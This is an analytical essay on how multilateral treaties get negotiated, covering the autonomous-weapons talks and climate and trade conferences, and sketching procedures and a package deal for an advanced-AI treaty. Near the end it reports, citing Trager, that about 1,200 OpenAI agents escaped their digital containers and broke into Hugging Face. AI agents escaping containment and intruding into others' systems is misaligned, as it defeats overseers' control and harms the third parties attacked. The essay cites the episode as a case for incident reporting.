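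The conference reached agreement at about 4:30 on Saturday morning, 21 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, Thöni said some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The parties agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus within two years. The expert group will draft it and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol.

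### A first draft or another delay

Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, both called the outcome a "significant achievement". In Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Nakamitsu stressed that a binding agreement was still possible. They argue that under the earlier mandates, experts only had to discuss the subject or list elements, whereas the parties have now agreed to write an instrument. The consensus included the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel, which include most of the countries whose weapons matter most.

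Critics saw the result as another postponement. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, another advocacy group, said governments were putting the problem off for two more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). UN Secretary-General Guterres had wanted a binding treaty finished by the end of 2026. Campaigners say armies have already used some of these weapons.

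The change of verb matters less than the critics suggest. In 2017 the General Assembly also told delegates to "elaborate" the text of the high seas treaty, and they negotiated one, but the Assembly had specified that the result would be legally binding. Climate negotiators postponed the choice of legal form in 2011 by agreeing to write "a protocol, another legal instrument or an agreed outcome with legal force", which became the Paris Agreement. The November 2026 mandate leaves open a purely voluntary document, which even the climate wording ruled out.

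Postponing the choice favours the governments that do not want a treaty. In 2028 the parties will need consensus to make the instrument binding, so Russia or the United States can still refuse after seeing the full text. This also makes drafting harder for supporters of a treaty, because strong wording gives those two countries a reason to reject binding force, while weak wording meant to win their agreement may still end up in a voluntary text.

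The mandate is still useful to them. It has a deadline, and the drafters can try to restore what the experts cut, as Switzerland has said they should. The November agreement is therefore a small step beyond the elements, but the major military powers have not yet had to concede anything.

### Three ways around the veto

Supporters of a treaty have other options, including one within the Convention. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can call a conference to negotiate a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out before the Review Conference. In September, 70 of the 128 parties wanted negotiations, which was already a majority, and Panama's delegate suggested exploring this route. It would stop Russia from blocking the start of negotiations, but perhaps not their result, because a new protocol must be adopted in the same way as the Convention, which states adopted by consensus.

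The General Assembly could adopt a treaty by vote, and 163 supporters would be more than enough. Officials from 96 countries attended its consultations on the subject in May 2025. But the test ban and the Arms Trade Treaty were finished texts when supporters took them to the Assembly. The experts' elements are not a treaty, so the Assembly would have to organise its own negotiation. It did not do so in 2024 because a few states, notably the United States, strongly opposed the idea, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024). Some supporters of a treaty also dislike the idea. In September, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. South Korea and India, which were less eager for a treaty, gave similar warnings.

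A group of willing states could act without either body, as the landmine group did. It could ban weapons that target people, which the ICRC wants, and restore the rules on manufacturing. Human Rights Watch has long favoured negotiating outside the Convention. It blames the lack of progress on four features of the forum: the parties have no common purpose, decide by consensus, set no deadlines and can exclude observers. The November mandate addresses only the lack of deadlines.

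Autonomous weapons would be harder to give up alone than mines were. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ mainly in their software, so a country could not easily check whether its neighbour had kept a promise to give up autonomous weapons. It would find it even harder to match a neighbour that had made no such promise. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the landmine treaty because of Russia. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* shows that all four joined the United States and others in proposing an alternative set of articles based on the existing law of war. Finland, which also left the landmine treaty, signed Brazil's statement, but it might hesitate to renounce a weapon that Russia was building.

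These routes may work best as a threat. Russia told the other parties in September that discussing the subject in any other forum would be counterproductive, so it seems to want the talks to stay where it has a veto. That may help explain why it accepted a mandate after obstructing the conference for five days. The supporters could use the next two years to write the strongest text they can, then take it to the Assembly if Russia or the United States blocks it in 2028. The Assembly would then have a finished draft to vote on, though the draft would probably still contain concessions to the states that had blocked it. Waiting also carries a risk that did not arise with nuclear tests. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI, notes that armed groups and criminals can buy some autonomous weapons or build their own.

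## Conditions under which the methods succeed or fail

Chairs have used the same few methods in talks that produced lasting treaties and in talks that produced nothing. The table compares these cases and adds three climate conferences with nearly the same members and rules. An indispensable state is one the agreement needs to achieve its main purpose. The cost of no agreement is what the states hardest to persuade stood to lose without one.

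| Case | States | Who wrote the decisive draft | Decision rule | Main trade | Cost of no agreement | Result | Did the indispensable states join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camp David, Sinai terms, 1978 | 2 and a mediator | President Carter | Both had to agree | Land for peace | High | Peace treaty | Yes |
| Law of the Sea, 1973–82 | About 160 | Committee chairs, then the conference's leaders | Consensus, then two-thirds | Passage, coastal zones, seabed mining | Low for the United States | Treaty, partly rewritten in 1994 | Most, but not the United States |
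| Chemical weapons, 1984–92 | About 40 | The chair | Consensus | Inspections, timetables, trade | High: rivals could keep their stocks | Treaty | Yes |
| Biological protocol, 1995–2001 | About 55 | The chair | Consensus | Inspections, secrecy, trade | Low: the 1972 ban continued | None | – |
| Uruguay Round, 1986–94 | Over 100 | Dunkel and the group chairs | Consensus | Farming, textiles, services, patents | High: loss of market access | WTO | Yes |
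| Doha Round, from 2001 | About 150 | Nobody: Lamy's 2008 proposals failed | Consensus | Farming and industrial tariffs | Low: existing access continued | Unfinished | – |
| Nuclear test ban, 1994–96 | About 60 | The chair | Consensus, then an Assembly vote | Inspection rules | Low while nobody tested much | Adopted, not in force | Nine of 44 have not |
| Landmines, 1996–97 | About 90 | Austria | Two-thirds if needed | Little: members shared the aim | Low for military powers | Treaty | Not the United States, Russia or China |
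| Criminal court, 1998 | About 150 | The Bureau | Majority vote | Jurisdiction, prosecutor, Security Council | Low for the United States | Treaty | Not the United States, Russia or China |
| Arms trade, 2012–13 | About 190 | The president | Consensus, then an Assembly vote | Weaker rules for wider support | Low for exporters | Treaty | China, but not the United States or Russia |
| High seas, 2018–23 | Over 150 | The president | Consensus, then two-thirds | Conservation for shared benefits | Moderate: a majority could go ahead | Treaty | China and Japan, but not the United States |
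| Pandemic Agreement, from 2021 | About 190 | The officers of the talks | Consensus sought, vote possible | Virus samples for vaccines | Low until the next pandemic | Adopted, annex unfinished | Not yet open for signature |
| Plastics, from 2022 | About 180 | Nobody: two chair's texts failed | Consensus in practice | Nothing for oil producers | Low for oil producers | Unfinished | – |
| Council of Europe AI treaty, 2022–24 | 57 and the EU | The chair and a closed drafting group | Consensus | Flexible duties for signatures | Low | Adopted, not in force | Many signed, few ratified |
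| Autonomous weapons, from 2014 | 128 | The chair | Consensus | Weaker wording for further talks | Low for military powers | Mandate to write an instrument | Undecided |
| Copenhagen climate talks, 2009 | About 190 | Five large countries | Consensus | Emission pledges for finance | Low: the talks would go on | "Took note" | They backed it, but the conference did not adopt it |
| Cancún climate talks, 2010 | 194 | The Mexican presidency | Consensus, over one objection | Pledges, finance, technology | Higher: the UN talks might have ended | Adopted | Yes |
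| Paris climate talks, 2015 | 195 | The French presidency | Consensus | National targets, finance | Higher: a second public failure | Treaty | Yes, but the United States later left |

A chair or mediator wrote the decisive draft in failed talks as well as successful ones, so that alone cannot be enough. The results match more closely how much the reluctant states stood to lose without an agreement. In the Sinai, chemical weapons and Uruguay talks, they stood to lose a lot, and all three agreements brought in the states they needed. But anyone who rates these potential losses already knows how the talks ended, which makes it easy to see large ones behind every success.

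### Whether a deal exists

Camp David shows most clearly that the methods need a deal to find. The same people settled the Sinai but not the West Bank, where there was probably no deal. Negotiators can also miss a deal that exists, as they did in Copenhagen. Kai Monheim, who studied the climate talks at the London School of Economics, reports that all the main countries supported the final compromise there. A year later in Cancún, governments adopted an agreement on largely the same terms. *The management of multilateral negotiations* (Monheim, 2015) found that their interests and relative power had hardly changed in between. Governments can also start talks with no deal in sight, as they did on production in the plastics talks.

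The set of possible deals can change during the talks. *Three islands of knowledge about negotiation in international organizations* (Odell 2010), a review of research, reports that governments in trade talks often change the worst terms they will accept, and that these changes are probably critical to breaking deadlocks. Negotiators try to bring them about by leaving the other side worse off if it refuses, as the United States and the European Community did when they left the old trade agreement.

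Negotiators may also misjudge what is possible. Odell describes experiments in which people were given the same information but different roles. Those assigned to one side of a dispute overestimated how well they would do without an agreement and underestimated how compatible the other side's aims were with their own. A mediator who talks to both sides can sometimes correct these mistakes.

### When the draft arrives

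A chair who drafts too early does not yet know what governments need, and one who drafts too late may find that governments have already committed themselves in public. Aguilar withheld his single text on the law of the sea in 1974, and delegates accepted a similar one a year later. Similarly, in October 2015 the officials running the preparatory sessions for the Paris climate talks released a shortened draft. Developing countries criticised it, and delegates put their proposals back in. Two months later the same governments accepted a compromise text from France (Walker and Biedenkopf 2020, *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*).

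Tibor Tóth's biological weapons text failed despite good timing. He issued it after six years of talks and months of private consultation, when he must have known every delegation's position, but one delegation was unwilling to agree. Austria, by contrast, could draft its landmine treaty before the negotiations began because the organisers had already chosen a total ban as the aim.

Delegates' consent to a single text may matter more than when it is introduced. Delegates agreed to let the chairs write the first Law of the Sea text, asked Adolf von Wagner for a chemical weapons draft, and chose to work from the French text in Paris. By contrast, the Danish hosts in Copenhagen decided on their own that the conference needed their draft.

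### Trust in the chair at three climate conferences

The climate conferences come closest to a controlled comparison, since nearly the same states discussed the same problem under the same consensus rule, but different hosts chaired the talks.

Denmark won the right to host the 2009 UN climate conference by promising Brazil and other developing countries a fair process and a legally binding treaty. Its government then split over how to negotiate. The climate minister, Connie Hedegaard, wanted to work through the UN's negotiating groups, whose text ran to about 200 pages with 2,000 bracketed options. Officials under the prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, thought that process was too slow and tested a compromise text with a few governments. Thomas Becker, the Danish negotiator whom developing countries knew best, resigned that October.

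A week before the conference, Denmark discussed its text in secret with 20 to 30 countries. On the second day, someone leaked a version to The Guardian. Most governments learned from the newspaper that the host had been writing an agreement without them, and the leaked version favoured the United States. When Denmark announced in the second week that it would present a compromise, many delegates rejected it without seeing it.

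The argument used up a day. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009), some delegates regretted the rejection because ministers and presidents could not bargain over texts so full of brackets. An experienced negotiator later told Walker and Biedenkopf that the Danish proposal was balanced and realistic, but that nobody trusted the Danes any more. A group of leaders then tried to draft an agreement line by line, and the United States settled the final terms with China, India, Brazil and South Africa.

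Rasmussen, who had replaced Hedegaard in the chair, called for a vote in the closing plenary and then admitted that he did not know "your rules". Bolivia, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela and Sudan opposed the Accord. Most of the criticism in the hall was about how the leaders had drafted the text rather than its content.

In Cancún, Mexico's foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, told delegates every day that there was no Mexican text and that every meeting was open to all of them. Ministers from rich and poor countries led consultations on the hardest subjects. On the last day she released a compromise text, and delegates gave her a standing ovation. Only Bolivia objected. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010) records her reply that consensus gave Bolivia the right to be heard but not to stop 193 other countries. She then declared the agreements adopted.

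At the Cancún climate talks, Bolivia's ambassador, Pablo Solón, insisted that there could be no consensus if a country explicitly objected. The American envoy, Todd Stern, replied that the practice had been "general agreement rather than consensus", according to Third World Network. Solón was using the usual definition, but he had no allies. The countries that had sided with Bolivia in Copenhagen accepted the Cancún agreements, after Mexico had spent much of the year consulting them.

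Espinosa also had an easier task than Rasmussen. Expectations were much lower, and delegates could build on what the leaders had settled in Copenhagen. They postponed decisions on the legal form of a future agreement and on new targets under the Kyoto Protocol, which obliged only developed countries to cut emissions. Many also feared that a second failure would end the UN talks.

For the Paris conference, France put a single team under Laurence Tubiana, a veteran of the climate talks, and made its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, the president. Fabius averaged one trip around the world a month. The French also gave jobs to delegates known for being difficult. One was Venezuela's Claudia Salerno, who had banged her nameplate on her desk in Copenhagen until her hand bled, because Rasmussen would not let her speak. She led the Paris talks on the preamble.

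After the first week, delegates chose a "bridging text" with compromises by the French and their helpers over a long compilation of everyone's proposals. This was unusual in climate talks. For the last two days, the French met a few delegations at a time behind closed doors and kept the main breakthroughs secret. The French could have proposed a weaker agreement that everyone would still have accepted, but they chose the more ambitious wording wherever they could.

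Delegates applauded the final text for ten minutes before they had read it. Then John Kerry, the American secretary of state, telephoned Fabius to say that the United States could not accept the word "shall". The text said that developed countries "shall" cut emissions across their whole economies, where earlier wording had said "should". A binding duty would have needed approval from a hostile Senate. The developing countries' group refused to change the word back. After tense private talks, which the Chinese helped to mediate, France presented "shall" as the secretariat's typing error, and delegates let the correction pass. France and its allies also persuaded Nicaragua to save its objections until after the adoption.

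Much else had changed since Copenhagen. The United States and China had issued a joint declaration on climate change in November 2014, renewable energy had become much cheaper, and scientists had published a more alarming assessment. Governments would also set their own national targets instead of bargaining over each other's. That makes a treaty easier to accept, so France probably had a wider range of possible deals than Denmark. Cancún is therefore a better test than Paris of what a chair can add.

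### How strong is the evidence on trust?

Monheim interviewed 55 negotiators, UN officials, organisers and observers about Copenhagen and Cancún, usually for about an hour.

| What the interviewees said | Copenhagen | Cancún |
|---|---|---|
| The process was transparent | 0% | 76% |
| The process was inclusive | 3% | 87% |

He also found that 95% supported Espinosa as president, while all of them said that Rasmussen's authority soon declined. He concludes that hosts can make agreement more likely by keeping the process open, organising it competently, earning personal authority, and creating settings where delegates explain their interests instead of repeating their positions. Walker and Biedenkopf reached a similar conclusion about Paris from 31 interviews and written accounts.

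However, the interviewees knew how the conferences had ended, and people tend to remember a successful meeting as well run. They overwhelmingly described the French process as transparent, although it finished with two days of secret meetings. Perhaps trust made the secrecy acceptable, or perhaps success led them to remember the process more favourably. Monheim and Walker also have a professional interest in the subject, because they work for a centre that advises conference hosts. *Paving the Way for Consensus* lists French presidencies of the climate talks among the centre's clients.

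*The 'power of process'* (Monheim, 2013), a larger comparison based on 62 interviews, added two more pairs of meetings. Trade ministers failed to launch a round in Seattle in 1999 but succeeded in Doha in 2001. Negotiators failed to agree on the Biosafety Protocol in Cartagena in 1999 but succeeded in 2000. In each pair the failure came first, so the second host could learn from it and use the compromises it had produced. A stronger test would include talks that failed again under a better chair. Doha also counts as a success only in that ministers agreed to begin a round, which they never finished.

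Trust in the chair does not guarantee agreement and is not always necessary for it. Most delegations trusted Tóth enough to work from his text, but he still failed to secure agreement. Paul Engo lost the confidence of the industrial countries by rewriting the seabed text, but the Law of the Sea Conference survived because its members took away his power to make changes alone.

### What chairs do with their power

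A trusted chair can still favour one side. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg argues that governments give chairs control over the agenda and the drafting because large talks easily fail without it. Delegates may have too many proposals to handle, or may hide what they would accept so well that nobody finds a deal. Chairs learn governments' real limits in private meetings, which EU diplomats call confessionals, and the French used the same technique in Paris. A chair who knows these limits can find a compromise, but can also choose the one their own government prefers.

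Tallberg, in *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union*, tested this with six negotiations between 1999 and 2002, when the EU's member states took turns in the chair for six months each. The subjects included car recycling, the budget and the admission of new members. He reconstructed each negotiation from documents and interviews, then asked whether it would have ended differently with another country in the chair. In all six, he found that the government in the chair, whether of a small country or a large one, made agreement easier and moved the result in its own favour.

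Tallberg deliberately chose six cases in which the chair's government wanted something far from the middle. This makes a chair's influence easier to detect but harder to achieve, and it means the cases cannot show how often chairs are biased. EU governments may also tolerate some bias because they expect their own turn in the chair, which delegates at a single UN conference cannot. Tallberg also reviewed trade, security and UN talks and found signs that chairs had the same power. His findings fit the student experiment in which settlements followed the bias of the mediator's last draft.

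### Small groups that speak for the rest

Tommy Koh's small group on the price of seabed mining worked partly because most of its members came from the developing countries' coalition. The leaders' group in Copenhagen was also formally representative. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the spokespersons for the African states, the poorest countries and the small islands all called the process legitimate and asked the conference to adopt the Accord. But a spokesperson cannot bind the members of a coalition, and under consensus a few dissenters were enough to block adoption. The dissenters also had a grievance that other delegates could understand, because President Obama had announced the agreement to the press before most delegations had seen it.

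Some small groups succeed without representing anybody else. The United States and the European Community settled the main farm dispute of the Uruguay Round between themselves, and the other members had little choice but to accept the package built around their compromise. Representation therefore matters most when the states left out of the talks can reject the result without serious harm to themselves.

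### The price of obstruction

Negotiators finished the high seas treaty under rules that let them vote as a last resort, while the plastics talks, where a vote is not possible in practice, are still deadlocked. But the chemical weapons talks succeeded without a vote because the key states wanted a treaty.

The threat of a rival forum can work against weak states as well as strong ones. Supporters of the landmine ban left a forum that military powers could block. By contrast, Monheim found that before the Cancún climate talks, smaller countries feared that powerful ones would move climate policy to their own meetings if the UN talks failed again.

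A vote can stop a state from blocking a treaty but cannot make it join, and economists who model environmental treaties find that getting states to join is the harder problem. Suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 5 and that each country's cut is worth 2 to every country. If three countries form a treaty, each pays 5 and receives 6, a gain of 1. If a fourth joins, each member pays 5 and receives 8, a gain of 3. But any one of the four could leave and receive 6 at no cost if the other three went on cutting. The treaty therefore stays at three members, even if there are 190 countries.

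The best-known early models, from 1993 and 1994, give much the same result. With identical countries and no extra incentives, only two or three typically join (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*). Later researchers added linked issues, penalties and ratification thresholds to enlarge the group, and Grabisch and colleagues found that a penalty for leaving can do so. In the example above, a penalty of more than 3 would be enough to keep any number of members in. The closing move of the Uruguay Round had a similar effect, because it meant countries would lose a lot by staying outside.

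### How wide the package should be

A package deal must cover enough issues to give every state that can block it a reason to accept. The high seas package did, but nobody has yet offered the oil producers a comparable trade in the plastics talks.

*Does Issue Linkage Work?* (Poast 2012) provides the best statistical evidence that linkage helps. Paul Poast collected data on military alliance talks in Europe between 1860 and 1945, including failed talks, which most earlier researchers had left out. He matched talks in which a government offered trade concessions with similar talks in which none did, and found that the offers substantially raised the chance of an agreement. His earlier estimate of the increase was 36 percentage points.

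Matching can only account for differences that a researcher can measure. Governments may have offered trade mainly when they already badly wanted the alliance, in which case the estimate overstates the effect of the offers. Alliances also usually have few members, so a concession to one country is less likely to upset others than it would be in talks among a hundred countries. But Davis's study of farm trade suggests that linkage can also help in much larger talks.

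Large packages also have drawbacks. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, cites a warning from a classic study of labour negotiations that parties with too many items spend their time sorting them instead of finding good trades. In 2008 a dispute over one farm safeguard blocked the whole Doha package. But the Uruguay Round was about as broad and succeeded, while the chemical weapons negotiators found enough trades within a single subject. The number of issues therefore seems to matter less than whether the last unhappy state still needs something from the package.

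### Famous cases and political will

These cases are a biased sample because researchers write about talks that ended in a famous treaty or a public collapse, and many of the accounts come from people who ran the talks. Proposals that never received a negotiating mandate leave few drafts to study. Case studies can therefore show how a method works but not how often it succeeds. Odell found that scholars had tested most ideas about international negotiation in a handful of cases at most.

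Whether a negotiation seems to have succeeded also depends on when it is judged. In 1983 the Law of the Sea Convention seemed to lack the countries it needed, but by 1998 nearly all of them except the United States had joined. The test-ban treaty seemed a major success in September 1996 but is still not in force.

Diplomats often blame failure on a lack of political will. That claim is hard to disprove if they infer the will from the result, so it should be tested against what governments did before the final draft appeared. President Bush gave up chemical retaliation ten months before Australia presented a complete text, and American negotiators had raised their objections to the biological protocol since 1995. In both cases the main power had taken its position before the draft appeared, and the draft probably affected the speed of the talks more than their outcome. In Copenhagen, the major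 powers had accepted a deal but the conference still could not adopt it, so procedure deserves more of the blame there.

According to Global Policy's *Book Review* of Monheim's work, good management matters when talks run by consensus and the governments' interests overlap only narrowly, which seems right. If the overlap is wide, an ordinary chair can probably manage. If there is none, Steinberg's account of trade talks suggests that agreement depends on whether powerful states can change what the others face without a deal.

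Procedure and political will affect each other, so even this division is too simple. Mexico's year of consultations made some governments more willing to agree. Governments that already want an agreement may find it easier to trust the chair, as the delegates in Paris did when they accepted the correction of the typing error.

The plastics talks will soon provide another test, since they have a new chair but the countries' interests conflict in nearly the same way as before. A treaty in March 2027 that limited production would be strong evidence that procedure can change the outcome, while one that left production out would mostly show that the oil producers had got what they wanted.

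## How the methods could be applied to a treaty on advanced AI

As of early December 2026, no government has a mandate to negotiate a treaty limiting advanced AI, but governments have agreed to talk about the risks, and researchers have written drafts that negotiators could start from. Any account of how such negotiations would go has to be inferred from earlier treaties.

### Talks and declarations in the autumn of 2026

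In September, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", because it leads China by at least a year.

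The two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had said he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. After the meeting, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The scope of this promise is unclear, because AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", and a single drone strike might count as the first but not the second. Three days before the meeting, the United States had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued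 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

Other governments have asked for more. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a declaration asking UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). A day after the signing, Stanciuc counted 21 countries (*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

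The United States, China, Britain and France were missing from the declaration, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), and the declaration does not say what the thresholds would be. The same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" but, as The Next Web reported, sets no deadlines. UN Secretary-General António Guterres then asked for a global framework within a year, though the UN's Global Dialogue has no mandate to negotiate one.

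GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) argued in July that the major powers were starting to agree on the most catastrophic risks. The Shenzhen meeting gives this some support. But neither president has said what he would give up to reduce those risks, which a treaty would have to settle.

### Candidates for a first text

The most complete draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out an agreement led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe.

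The draft measures a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs above 10²⁴ would be illegal. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that upper limit, so companies could no longer train models as large as they already know how to build, though people could keep using existing ones. States would move any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's top-grade H100 chips into monitored facilities. They would also ban some research, because better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous.

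MIRI's *Summary* describes an agreement governed by an Executive Council, which would decide unanimously and at first include only the United States and China. A technical body would update the thresholds, subject to the Council's veto. In an emergency, the technical body's director could change a key threshold alone for up to 30 days.

The legal scholars José Villalobos and Matthijs Maas have proposed a framework convention, which would set general goals first and leave firmer duties to later protocols. Governments used this approach to protect the ozone layer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the Vienna Convention on ozone imposed no binding emissions cuts because governments were not yet sure which measures they needed. He thinks AI is developing too fast for this approach, and would set the limits first and postpone only the conditions for lifting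 them.

Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, sees little hope at present for a binding treaty on the pace of AI. In Foreign Affairs, Trager (2026) proposes a standards body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering. The leaders of the G7 countries created the Task Force in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether governments regulate their banks properly, without inspecting the banks itself. It lists the countries that fail, and banks then avoid them. An AI body would judge governments in the same way and ask its members to trade AI technology only with countries that met its standards.

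| Design | Who would draft | Who could block | What they would trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | The United States and China | Either of them | Each stops in return for proof that the other has stopped |
| Framework convention | Probably a committee open to all states | Any state, if the committee works by consensus | Little at first, more in the protocols |
| Trager's standards body | Whichever governments are willing | Nobody could stop the others from founding it | Access to AI technology for proper regulation |
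| The institution in the leaders' declaration | UN members | Depends on its rules, which nobody has written | Not stated, though the declaration also asks for wider access to expertise |

Trager's design is the quickest to set up and needs no consensus. Its weakness is that the Task Force disciplines countries that need dollars and foreign banks, whereas an AI body would most need to influence the United States, which has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). Dutch and South Korean suppliers could in theory cut off American companies, but their governments seem very unlikely to order it. Still, Trager thinks the United States and China would probably both join, especially if their trading partners had.

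Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable*. The United States might join such a body more readily, but a body built around democracies would have trouble limiting what China does.

### One possible procedure

Negotiators could combine these designs. They might begin with a short text agreed between the United States and China, because no limit on advanced AI would work without both countries. It would cover only what the two must settle themselves: how much AI training to allow, how to verify compliance, and what happens after a violation.

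Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept the other's draft. Jimmy Carter solved this problem at Camp David by supplying his own draft, but no outside power has that much influence over both the United States and China. It would be more realistic for one drafter from each side to work with a diplomat from a third country, who would write the text. Singapore is a plausible choice because it signed the September declaration and two of its diplomats have presided over successful ocean conferences. The drafters could use MIRI's text as something to criticise, without either side endorsing it.

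Negotiators could also begin with easier promises. MIRI suggests a joint commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyber attacks on critical infrastructure, followed by early notice of major training runs and then negotiated limits. In The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, similarly ranks a ban on obviously dangerous uses as the most feasible agreement, followed by testing models before release and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. In trade talks, however, once WTO members had settled the easy subjects separately, those that wanted farm reform had less to offer in exchange for it. This suggests that the hard items should stay linked to each other, even if the easy ones go first.

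The negotiation would next have to include the countries that supply the chip industry. Most AI chips are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. China does not accept Taiwan as a state, so Taiwan could not sign as one. Taiwan belongs to the WTO as a separate customs territory, and negotiators might use a similar arrangement.

Every other state would then have to consider a text it did not write, which is how the Copenhagen climate talks went wrong. To reduce this risk, the General Assembly could call an open conference before the two powers had finished, and settle the voting rule in the mandate, as it did for the high seas treaty. The American-Chinese text would be submitted as a proposal, with the articles on benefits and representation still unwritten. Once delegates had made their positions clear, they could ask the chair to draft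 a complete text.

A two-thirds vote would remain as a last resort, mainly to stop a small group from holding up the conference. It could not bind the United States or China, so the treaty should take effect only when both have joined. The rule could name them, or it could require members that together hold more than 85% of the world's AI computing capacity. The Korea Times puts China's share at about 15%, so on these estimates the treaty could not take effect without China or the United States, and no other state could block it. If a third country's share grew past 15% before the treaty took effect, its membership would also be required. States would argue about how to measure capacity, but the rule would be much less fragile than the test ban's list of 44 required states.

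The numbers would go into technical annexes, because they would soon be out of date. Suppose that better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year. After two years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves what once took nine times as much, so the parties would have to cut the number to about 1.1 × 10²³ to keep the limit equally strict. Waiting for every party to accept each change, as the Council of Europe's AI treaty requires, would be far too slow.

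A faster rule might let the technical body propose a new threshold that takes effect after 30 days unless the United States, China or a third of the other members object. At the Law of the Sea Conference in 1982, the American delegation objected strongly to binding the United States to amendments it had not accepted, and the Senate would probably object too. The treaty could reassure senators by limiting any change made through the annex to a factor of ten. With efficiency tripling each year, that would cover about two years of progress before governments had to decide again.

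### An illustrative package

Countries that were never going to build advanced AI would gain little from the limits alone, and the United States would have to give up a great deal. A package could give each group a reason to accept. The package here is invented, and its guesses about what each government would value are based on earlier bargains.

| Subject | United States | China | Other states that produce AI or chips | States without frontier developers |
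|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Stops at the agreed scale but keeps using its present models | Accepts the same limit, so the American lead stops growing | Accept the same limit and get seats on the council | Promise not to host banned training |
| Verification | Admits inspectors, who may not copy company secrets | The same, and sends inspectors to American sites | Open their large data centres and chip factories | Report large purchases of chips and supply some of the inspectors |
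| Chips | Sells China chips that run models but cannot practically train new ones | Keeps exporting critical minerals | Sell chips and equipment only to members | Can buy chips on members' terms |
| Benefits | Reserves some computing capacity for poorer members | The same | The same, in proportion to capacity | Use that capacity from the first day |
| Incidents | Reports serious ones within a fixed time | The same | The same | Receive warnings and technical help |

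The most promising trade is chips for critical minerals. The United States restricts chip sales to China partly because a chip that runs a model can usually train one too. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group that studied a pause, describes chips designed only to run approved models. China could buy these without gaining the ability to train a rival to the best American systems. In return, it could make its critical mineral exports dependable. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China had suspended its ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November.

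This offer may lose value with time. Bessent said China had ordered few of the second-tier Nvidia chips it is allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, American chips will remain useful as a concession for a while, but less so each year.

The Pandemic Agreement is a warning for states without frontier developers, because poorer countries are still waiting for its terms on vaccines. An AI treaty could set these states' share of AI computing capacity in its text, much as the high seas treaty set an interim payment. The United States, China and the European Union together have roughly 95% of that capacity. If each reserved 2% of its own for poorer members, those members would get about 1.9% of the world's total. That is more than a third of the 5% or so that all the remaining countries now have together, so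 poorer members would gain a lot while the three would be giving up little.

Incident reporting requires countries to trade the fewest concessions, because they all gain from a warning. Trager recounts that in 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped their digital containers and broke into Hugging Face, the largest repository of AI models. Other governments would want to hear of such an event within hours. But a country that reports one reveals a weakness and may be penalized, much as a country that reports a disease outbreak risks losing trade. The treaty could therefore protect countries that report promptly from punishment and treat concealment as the violation.

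### Would the leading states rather race?

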